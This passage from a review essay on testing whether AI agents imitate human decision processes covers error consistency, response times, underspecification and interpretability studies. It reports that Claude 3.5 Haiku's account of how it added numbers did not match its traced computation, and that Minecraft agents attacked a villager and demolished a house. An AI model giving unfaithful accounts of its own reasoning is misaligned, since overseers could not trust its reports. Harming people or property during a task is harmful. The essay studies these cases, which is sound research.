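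Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given Centaur's version of the experiments to people. In one task, participants saw colours on a screen and had to press a button quickly or hold back, whereas Centaur is given the text "You see colour1". So Centaur lacks some of the information people used even before anyone deletes anything. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur could probably learn to predict impossible data just as well, such as data from people who remember long lists better than short ones, which a theory of memory would rule out.

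Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to these critics. According to Orr and colleagues, the first draft of the Centaur paper claimed that Centaur was the first unified model of human cognition, and the published version is more cautious. It presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory, and leaves developing that theory to future research.

The published paper also gives an example of how Centaur can help psychologists without thinking as people do. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of known reliability. Binz and colleagues had another language model propose a strategy: choose the product with more good ratings, and in a tie follow the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit for which lower is better, this strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the strategy was missing something predictable in people's choices.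 Binz and colleagues examined the choices that Centaur predicted much better and found that people had sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the strategy's two rules scored 71.7.

Oh and Gobet recommend smaller models for the same purpose, if they get their accuracy from the information in the experiment. If a model does well because it uses the participant's earlier choices, a psychologist could waste a lot of time looking for the explanation in the task. In the product experiment, the explanation was in the task, since the improved strategy used only the ratings and two numbers that Binz and colleagues fitted to each participant.

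## Comparing errors, response times and choices in new situations

Deleting part of the input, as Liu and Ding did with Centaur, works as a test only if the researcher knows what information people used. Other tests need only data on how people and the agent behave in the same situations. A researcher can check whether both make errors in the same cases, whether both take longer on the same cases, and whether they still agree in situations unlike the training data.

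### Errors in the same cases

Two chess players who each blunder in one position out of five may blunder in different positions. If they choose their moves by the same process, they should tend to blunder in the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduces a measure based on this idea, called error consistency. It applies to any task with right and wrong answers and depends only on whether each observer was right.

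Two observers who are usually right will often agree by luck. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency compares the agreement the researcher observes, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

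Suppose both observers are right 80% of the time. By chance they would agree in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of cases. If they agree in 90%, then $\kappa = 0.22/0.32$, or about 0.69. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when the two accuracies are equal, this is the value you would get if the second observer copied the first in 69% of cases and answered independently in the rest.

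Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a picture. These had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten people saw each test picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. In one set of 1,280 pictures, software had given each object the surface texture of a different object, so that shape and texture suggested different answers. The error consistencies on these pictures were:

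| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The two networks made mostly the same mistakes, but their overlap with people's mistakes was barely above chance. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not make more human-like mistakes here or on line drawings. The more accurate networks did make more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, where people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%.

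Geirhos and colleagues present error consistency as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared process. High consistency is even weaker evidence for imitation agents, because they train on people's mistakes, while the classifiers they tested learned only correct labels. Maia-2, for example, learned to predict weak players' blunders. High consistency on chess positions like those in the training data therefore adds little evidence beyond a high matching rate.

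A low $\kappa$ can also be misleading, because $\kappa$ has a ceiling below 1 when the accuracies differ. If a person is right 75% of the time and a program is right 95% of the time, they can agree in at most 80% of cases, since both are right in at most 75% and both wrong in at most 5%. They would agree in 72.5% of cases by chance, so $\kappa$ can't exceed $0.075/0.275 = 0.27$. Two people reached 0.331 in the experiment above, so a program can score as less human-like than a second person just by making fewer mistakes.

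Measurements of consistency are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures, with accuracies around 75%. When they added confidence intervals to a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, the main finding, that people were more consistent with one another than the networks were with people, still held. The ranking of the networks mostly did not, because each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

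More recent networks have narrowed the gap. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of pictures unlike those in web-scale training data, the consistency between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, all commercial, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic that accepts pictures, had the highest consistency. The median for the other thirty was 78% of the consistency between people.

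Eighty pictures are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, and silhouettes were the easiest of the altered pictures for networks in 2020. Part of the thirty models' shortfall may come from their higher accuracy. Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy leaves $\kappa$ free to vary, but it still limits how high $\kappa$ can go when a model makes far fewer mistakes than people. The four models that matched people on silhouettes may not resemble people on other tests. Across four tests of how models group shapes, colours and objects, a model's rank on one test poorly predicted its rank on another, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

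### Cases that take longer

Geirhos and colleagues mention Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for putting a list in order, to show that the same answers can come from different processes. The two procedures always produce identical outputs, so comparing their answers or errors cannot distinguish them. Their running times can differ, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

The simplest version of Quicksort takes the first number in the list, compares every other number with it, puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same with each group. Its worst case for eight numbers is a list that is already in order. All the other numbers are larger than the first, so each round puts only one number in place, and the total is $7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 28$ comparisons. A list in random order takes about 17 on average. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then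 merges the halves. It needs 12 comparisons for the ordered list, which is its minimum for eight numbers, and never more than 17. Someone could therefore tell the two procedures apart just by timing them on different lists.

The same reasoning applies to a person and an agent. Suppose both run one algorithm that takes $n(x)$ steps in case $x$. Their times are then roughly

$$T_{\text{person}}(x) = a_1 + b_1\, n(x), \qquad T_{\text{agent}}(x) = a_2 + b_2\, n(x).$$

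If a person and an agent use the same algorithm, the constants in their response times can be very different, since chips are faster than neurons. But a case that is slow for one is slow for the other, and the two sets of times are perfectly correlated apart from noise. If the correlation is low even though people's times are reliable, the person and the agent don't share the algorithm at the level of detail where steps take time. That counts against the strong equivalence that Pylyshyn and Buller describe. A high correlation doesn't establish strong equivalence, because different algorithms can be slow on the same cases, as in the extreme example of Townsend's two ways of checking digits.

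Most imitation agents can't usefully be compared with people on response times. VPT's network, like Maia's, takes the same computing time for every input, so its times can't correlate with human ones. In a narrow sense, this shows that the network and people aren't running the same steps, since people take longer over hard positions. The times that Allie and Centaur output are predictions of human times, not measures of the models' own computing time, so they don't help with this comparison.

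CORnet-S is a recurrent network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so its answer develops over time. It reproduces a measure of how long monkeys need to recognise an object, but its mistakes resembled those of ResNet-50, which is not recurrent, and hardly resembled people's. Although the timing comparison involved monkeys and the error comparison involved people, the case suggests that a network can pass a test of timing but fail a test of errors.

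Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate text before they answer, also take longer on some problems than on others because they write more. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of this text at every move while such models learned unfamiliar video games. Over the first 210 moves of one run, a model wrote at length at the start of each attempt and whenever something new happened, such as its first contact with an unknown object. It wrote much less during routine moves, and less overall as it got to know the game.

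A person would probably stop to think at similar moments to the model, but checking this would require data on people's pauses at the same points in the same games. If harder problems have longer descriptions, both people and models will take longer to read them, which could produce a false match, so researchers should compare problems with descriptions of equal length. The length of the text a model writes is also only a rough measure of effort, because some models are wordier than others. A good correlation between text length and human response times across problems would still be more informative than Allie's predicted times, provided that nobody had trained the model to match human times.

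### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

The tests so far can use ordinary situations. However, an agent that follows the wrong cue may make the same mistakes as a person and take as long to respond, as long as the wrong cue and the right one coincide. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that predict held-out data equally well. These models may behave very differently when the data change.

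Underspecification differs from the problem with the dashboard light. The light is a false cue, but it predicts the recorded braking better than whatever a network can learn of the driver's actual reasons, so every clone trained on the same footage should tend to make the same mistake. An underspecified training procedure can give two clones different faults even when they learn from the same data in the same way. The cause may be as arbitrary as the networks' random starting weights.

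One of the examples in D'Amour and colleagues' study needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

so the early data determine only this difference. Suppose it is 0.2 a day. Then $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two pairs describe the first weeks equally well. Let the epidemic run its course, and the first predicts a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, while the second predicts 4.5%. More early data wouldn't help, just as more recordings wouldn't help when footsteps and shadows always coincide.

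D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in real data. They built 1,000 models to predict the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the models differed in which variant they used from each such group. The models did about equally well on British patients. On patients from other backgrounds, their accuracy varied far more, and a model's rank on British patients barely predicted its rank on the others (correlation 0.135). The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. Each classified about 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points, but this left substantial uncertainty about how well each copy would classify altered pictures.

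Researchers could easily run the same experiment on imitation agents by training several clones with different random numbers and comparing what they do in new situations. If the clones act differently, the recordings did not determine what to do there, and any clone that acts like a person does so partly by luck. If the clones all act alike, they could still all be wrong. The classifiers in the 2020 error study had different designs but made many of the same mistakes, and people mostly did not make those mistakes. Similar networks may all rely on certain cues more than people do.

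Abstraction puzzles can be ambiguous in the same way. The solver sees a few examples of a grid of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. If the largest shape is kept in every example and is always blue, "keep the blue shape" also fits. Beger and colleagues (2025) found that AI models sometimes reached correct answers using rules the puzzle designers had not intended. Counting correct answers does not distinguish such a solution from a person's unless the test includes a puzzle where the rules give different answers, such as one in which the largest shape is red.

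### Looking for known human effects

Researchers can check whether an agent shows the regularities that decades of research have documented in human behaviour. Programs that predict the paths of cars are a good test case, because they learn from recordings of human drivers and developers usually judge them by a single average error. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) fitted three such programs to recordings of traffic on two American highways. Each program received three seconds of a vehicle's path and predicted the next five.

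The first regularity is that a driver joining the highway goes first if they would reach the merging point clearly before the car already on the highway, and otherwise waits. The second is the courtesy lane change, in which a driver on the highway moves over to make room for someone joining.

| Program | Typical error after 5 seconds | Takes other vehicles into account | Reproduces who merges first | Reproduces courtesy lane changes |
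|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-LSTM | 4.49 m | yes | yes | no |
| IPBT | 5.62 m | yes | yes | no |
| BIP-KM | 6.21 m | no | yes | no |

All three programs reproduced the order of merging almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. BIP-KM did so even though it predicts each vehicle separately and ignores the others. Human drivers watch each other when they merge, but the order follows mostly from the cars' positions and speeds. Reproducing the order is therefore no evidence that a program does anything like watching the other car.

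The courtesy lane change looks like a better test, because the other car is the driver's only reason to move over. But the evidence that human drivers show this effect is weak. Srinivasan and colleagues compared human drivers' lane changes with and without a conflict on two highways, looking back one to five seconds before the merge. Only one of the ten comparisons showed a significant difference ($p = 0.037$). With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about 40%.

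The programs were also at a disadvantage because the researchers used only the path to which each program gave the highest probability. If drivers change lanes 20% of the time in some situation, a program with the right probabilities will still give staying in lane the highest probability, so it will appear never to change lanes there. This may be one reason why CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest average error, predicted the fewest lane changes on both highways. Drawing paths at random according to each program's probabilities would be a fairer test of whether it behaves like drivers.

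Variation between people is itself a pattern in human behaviour, and an agent can miss it even when its results look human. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave language models a task from an earlier experiment with people. In each of 60 rounds, a seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, and bidders then compete for the item. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher.

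| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |

The profits are nearly the same because they depend mainly on what the bidders are willing to pay, but the models chose lower and much more uniform reserve prices than people did. Feng and colleagues then turned the models into rough imitation agents by showing them a person's earlier rounds and asking them to continue. This narrowed the gap, but the models' choices still varied less than people's. All three models are from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

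A much larger comparison covers models released up to April 2026. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format that works both as a web page for people and as a prompt for a model. The experiments are about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, and many have no correct answer. The team gave them to 50 language models, ten times each, and calculated how well the models' average responses predicted people's.

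| Type of experiment | Best model ($R^2$) | One half of the people predicting the other ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models came closer to people, but improved much more slowly on these experiments than on tests of mathematics and programming. $R^2$ here is a squared correlation, so a model whose ratings were always half of people's would still score a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of answers. As in the auctions, a model's answers hardly varied when they asked the same question repeatedly, so they asked each model what share of people would give each answer. A good score on that question shows that a model can predict how people differ, but not that it answers as one of them would.

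Wu and colleagues do not compare response times. Most of the models they tested were not imitation agents like Centaur, so their answers show how much human-like judgment comes from learning to continue text and from later training. The models could easily reach the 0.59 while using a different decision process from people.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The hardest new situation for an imitation agent is one in which nobody has shown it what to do. Botos, Kumar and their colleagues tested people and machines in this situation with twelve simple video games. Thirty-two people each learned six of the games in a brain scanner. The objects were plain coloured squares, and players had to learn by trial and error which were dangerous, which could be pushed and how to win. Eight reasoning models received the same information as text (the objects' colours and positions) and had no training on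 the games. The comparison also included two reinforcement-learning programs and EMPA, a program that keeps a list of possible rules and simulates them to plan.

The researchers counted the moves each player needed to win a level for the first time and then to win it again. For first wins, they measured the distance between a program's distribution of move counts and people's on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the two distributions are the same.

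| Player | Distance from people, first win | Median moves to win again |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| EfficientZero (reinforcement learning) | 3.22 | 40 |
| DDQN (reinforcement learning) | 3.07 | 189 |

The reasoning models needed about as many moves as people to find out how a level worked. When winning a second time, people who have worked out the rules take a direct route, but some of the models repeated their first winning route move for move, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. They probably did this because the first win was still in their input, where it was easy to copy. Larger models in one family repeated the route less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did so at all. EMPA, a much simpler program that works with explicit rules, was close to people both in learning a level and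 in winning it again.

The conditions differed in ways that didn't clearly favour either side. People had 60 seconds per level and then moved on whether or not they had won. The models had to win twice in a row to move on, and had a limited number of moves but no clock. The team cut the human records to fit the models' rules. People won 75% of their levels, and the models between 11% and 65%. Counting moves also leaves out the thinking between them, when a model could write pages but a person had only a moment. Similar distributions of move counts don't show that people and models had trouble with the same levels. Comparing them level by level, as error consistency does for pictures, would be a stricter test.

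The brain scans fit this mixed result. The reasoning models' internal activations predicted brain activity about ten times better than those of the reinforcement-learning programs. But when Botos and colleagues changed the models' inputs, they found that the match depended on how a model represented the current state of the game, not on its planning or written reasoning. The scans therefore offer little support for the idea that the models make decisions as people do.

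### What good adaptation proves

Most of these tests are better at refuting a shared process than at supporting one. But a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) gives behaviour more weight as evidence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings, a description of what causes what and how strongly.

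They consider an agent that observes part of its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a score, called utility. A change is a "local intervention" if it replaces the value $v$ of some variable by $f(v)$ without regard to the other variables, as when someone moves every object two metres to the left or fixes a switch in the "on" position. The changes also include mixtures, in which different interventions occur with given probabilities. Suppose that for each of these changes $\sigma$ we know the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$, and that it never falls short of the best possible policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ by more than a small amount $\delta$:

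$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

Then, for almost all such tasks, we can use the policies to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the utility. If $\delta$ is 0, the reconstruction is exact. If $\delta$ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the model may miss some weak causes. Conversely, someone with a good causal model can work out a good policy for every such change.

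The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. In an invented example, a player must decide whether to turn round but cannot see a door behind them. Turning gains a point if an enemy is there and loses a point if not, so the best policy is to turn when the chance of an enemy is above one half. In the recordings, enemies are often around when the door is open, but this might be because they came through it or because they leave doors open behind them.

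A researcher now holds the door open in a share $r$ of rounds, and removes any enemy in the remaining rounds. If holding the door open brings an enemy 80% of the time, the overall chance of an enemy is $0.8r$, and an agent that has adapted perfectly starts to turn round when

$$0.8\,r > 0.5, \quad \text{that is, when } r > 0.625.$$

The researcher doesn't need to know the 80% in advance, because the switching point reveals it. She then repeats the test with the door held shut. If the chance of an enemy is then below one half, the agent never turns, so she mixes in rounds with a guaranteed enemy instead and finds where it switches. A difference between the two chances shows that the door affects the enemies. Two agents that fitted the recordings equally well, but each with a different explanation of the door, would give different results in this test.

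Earlier arguments seemed to rule out learning about an agent's decision process from matching behaviour, but tests in new situations can recover some of that information. The shadow clone fits the recorded moments but could not keep doing well if someone removed the shadows or put them in random places. The theorem also covers an imitation agent that predicts a person's recorded actions, because it treats prediction as a decision with accuracy as the utility. If such an agent kept predicting well after every change to what the person could see and hear, it must have learned roughly which of those things cause the person's actions. De Haan and colleagues' proof about the causes of an expert's braking is closely related.

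The theorem has demanding conditions, though. The agent's decision must not change the surroundings that affect its score. This holds for an agent that predicts the next action in a recording, but not for one that plays the game or drives the car. The range of changes must also include interventions on everything relevant, and no test comes close to that. For an agent that predicts people, these interventions would include changes inside the people themselves, such as to their mood or an earlier decision to overtake.

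Even then, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies. Block's lookup table would qualify if it included the right reply for every possible change. So the theorem shows what information the agent must have, but not how the agent stores or uses it. Anderson's picture and his propositional description of a tilted letter would meet this condition equally well.

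A causal model of the world is different from a person's reasons for acting. In a game, it might include the fact that enemies make footsteps, but not what a player wanted, whether they noticed the sound, or how hearing it led them to turn round. People also often act on a poor model. Suppose drivers misjudge distances in fog and follow the car in front too closely. An agent rewarded for safe driving that adapted well to fog would keep a larger gap, so its better model would make it less like the drivers it learned from. An agent rewarded for predicting those drivers would have to learn how fog affects their judgment, but it could do so without misjudging distances itself.

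## Looking inside the agent

Tests of behaviour give only indirect evidence of how an agent uses its information. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also study its computation directly, by finding out what its internal numbers represent and whether its actions depend on them.

### Attention, probes and interventions

Many current agents are built around a transformer, a type of network in which components called attention heads gather information from different parts of the input, such as earlier video frames or the squares of a chessboard. A head compares a list of numbers for the part it is working on, the query $q$, with a list for each part $j$, the key $k_j$. It then takes a weighted average of the information $v_j$ that the parts hold. Leaving out a scaling constant,

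$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

The attention weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and a plot of them shows which frames or squares the head gives the most weight. A high weight doesn't prove that a frame or square matters, because $v_j$ may contain nothing useful or later layers may not use the head's output.

If a probe succeeds, like those that Jiao and colleagues used on Maia-2, the network's internal numbers contain the fact in question, or something that goes with it. In the invented shooting game, a probe for footsteps could be right 98% of the time on the shadow clone by picking up the shadow. Even when a network stores a fact separately, it may not use it. Suppose the clone also receives sound, and its last layer works with two numbers that are 1 or 0, $s$ for a shadow and $f$ for footsteps:

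$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{turn})}{1-\pi(\text{turn})} = 6s - 3 + 0 \cdot f.$$

A probe can read $f$ perfectly, although $f$ has no effect on what the clone does.

To find out whether the network uses a fact, researchers have to change an internal number while keeping the input the same, and watch the action. In the example, changing $f$ from 0 to 1 does not affect the action, while changing $s$ raises the probability of turning from 5% to 95%. Since everything else stayed the same, the change in $s$ must have caused the change in the action. Such interventions include ablation, which sets a number to zero or to its average; activation patching, which replaces it with its value from another situation; and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to many numbers at once.

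Interventions can also be misleading. Setting part of the network to zero may create a state that never occurs in normal operation, so the network may break down for reasons unrelated to the fact under study. If two parts carry the same information, removing one may change nothing even though both normally contribute.

### The Minecraft agent and the villager

Jucys and colleagues studied the reward-trained version of VPT with attention plots, ablation and steering. Its transformer has 64 attention heads and a memory of 6.4 seconds. The heads gave most weight to the last three or four frames and to some earlier key frames. One key frame showed a block of dirt that the agent had just destroyed, and another showed the game's message that the agent had made a stone pickaxe. The team suspects that the key frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached, but calls this speculation.

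The agent could work out what stage it has reached from the tools visible in a single frame, but it also copes when its tools are in unusual slots or visible only in an open menu. When the researchers erased its memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. This shows that the agent uses its memory, though not that it depends on the key frames in particular. Jucys and colleagues conclude from the agent's short memory that VPT has probably learned to play differently from people. They compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician who could still play long piano pieces after amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory.

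One head mostly attended to every fourth frame. It kept doing so when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so at least part of the pattern came from the network rather than from events in the game.

To test what the agent takes for a tree, the researchers replaced a tree's trunk with a villager, a computer-controlled character in brown clothes. They put leaves above its head and held it still with invisible blocks, because villagers normally walk away when attacked. This is a conflict case, because the scene has the colours and layout of a tree but contains a person. In roughly 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. Pictures of what one of the network's early layers responded to also showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

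The team then made a pattern for "tree" by subtracting the network's internal numbers in an empty field from its numbers in front of a tree. Adding three times this pattern made the agent keep punching the air, and subtracting it stopped the agent from punching a tree in front of it. So the pattern influences the decision to attack, but it also affects other behaviour, because the agent with the added pattern could no longer do tasks it had managed before. A simpler fix was to block any attack to which the policy gave a probability below 99%. This protected the villager, but the agent then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

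Smaller interventions usually had no effect. The researchers set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, for every frame of a 15-second recording. The probability of attacking changed noticeably only when the agent was already uncertain. When the agent faces a tree, that probability is often above 99.99%, and no single output made a difference.

Watching the agent play was an unreliable way to study it because its behaviour varied between runs. The first time the researchers gave it enough logs at the start to make a crafting table, before they had begun recording, it picked them up, dropped them and went to look for trees. They had to run more than 500 further episodes, about 125 hours of processor time, before it did this again. In most of the others, it used the logs sensibly. In another test, the agent could either chop a tree or mine diamond ore, which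 gave 20 times the reward. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. The team therefore preferred to compare the policy's probabilities on a fixed recording, which come out the same every time.

Imitation alone may not explain the attack on the villager, because the agent was also trained with rewards after the cloning stage. The reward for collecting logs could have made it quicker to attack anything that looked like a trunk. Running the same scene with the original clone would help to separate the two explanations, but Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained network, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". They also briefly tried Steve-1, an agent that extends VPT with human gameplay videos and text instructions. When they told it to chop trees near a village, it spent several minutes demolishing a house. This suggests that the fault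 is not unique to one network, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can sometimes describe a small network's whole algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With twelve hours, 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of twelve, and learned to place them around a circle, with the number $a$ at the point

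$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa),$$

where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next.

A network with ordinary attention used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, as in $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}}(c) = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

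A network whose attention weights the researchers had fixed could not easily multiply, and it found another method. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers,

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The scores are

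$$Q_{\text{pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor doesn't depend on $c$, so both algorithms give the same answer. But the Pizza algorithm's scores shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 10 and the second to 12. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

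The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. Another test compared how small changes to the internal representation of each input number affect the score. The effects are the same if the network averages the two representations, but generally differ if it multiplies them. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

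The two networks can be distinguished by their full sets of scores, though not by their answers alone, because only the Pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the numbers being added are. Researchers usually test published chess and driving agents on their most probable action, which would miss this kind of difference. Both networks were trained on the same sums, so the data did not determine which algorithm each one learned. The design of an imitation agent's network may likewise affect the process it learns, whatever process the people in the recordings used.

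### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined addition in a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from October 2024. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of 30 million "features", which often stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how the features affect one another, then tested the result by changing the corresponding signals in the original model.

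To calculate 36 + 59, the model works along two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths.

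Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, whereas training shaped its calculation without that guide. The model adds correctly and describes addition correctly, but it shows behavioural resemblance without process resemblance because it explains addition as a person would and calculates differently. This also weakens self-reports as evidence. A player's remark "I misread the map" can help to separate a mistake from a preference, but a similar remark from a model trained on human text may only be what a person would have said.

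The feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. To predict the year in a journal reference, the model sometimes adds the volume number to the year before the journal began. In one such case, the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model was using the feature.

### Planning inside a chess network

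In these cases the inside looked less human than the behaviour suggested. Sometimes it looks more human. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network from Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. With Leela's search switched off, the network chooses moves in a single pass and still plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It might do this by recognising good patterns in the current position, without considering what would happen next.

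The team started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since pattern recognition might be enough to solve them, and from the rest kept those that Leela's network got right. This left about 22,500 puzzles with a known best line of at least three half-moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move).

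The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They changed a detail of the position that mattered to the strong network but not to the weak one, then copied the resulting numbers for one square into the network's calculation for the original position. They measured the effect on the log-odds of the best move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. Patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average in one of the later layers, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest drop among the 61 ordinary squares was 0.55.

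They also found a head that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate move. Setting one attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the later move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights. The probe alone would show only that the network contains a prediction of the later move, but together with the interventions it shows that the prediction affects the choice.

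The network is a kind of clone, though not of people. It was trained to reproduce the choices of a search program that tried out continuations, guided by an earlier network, and it seems to have developed some look-ahead of its own. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that imitation can carry over a process as well as behaviour, though Jenner and colleagues don't know the exact algorithm. They chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and didn't test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly from position to position.

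In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network often works out the winning move but plays another. They applied its final step, which turns internal numbers into move probabilities, to every earlier layer. In 8,648 puzzles an earlier layer's output favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The three tests from Jenner and colleagues gave similar results here, with somewhat weaker effects, so the look-ahead was still working. The late layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, but 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

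The training method did not favour this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the training data and found that, on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average. The network had probably learned that safe moves are usually good and applied this to puzzles where they were not. An intervention can therefore show that a computation affects the action without showing that it determines the action.

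Planning has turned up in other networks too. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 of agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before the model began the line that would end with the word. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a different line ending in "habit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes.

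### How much the inside can settle

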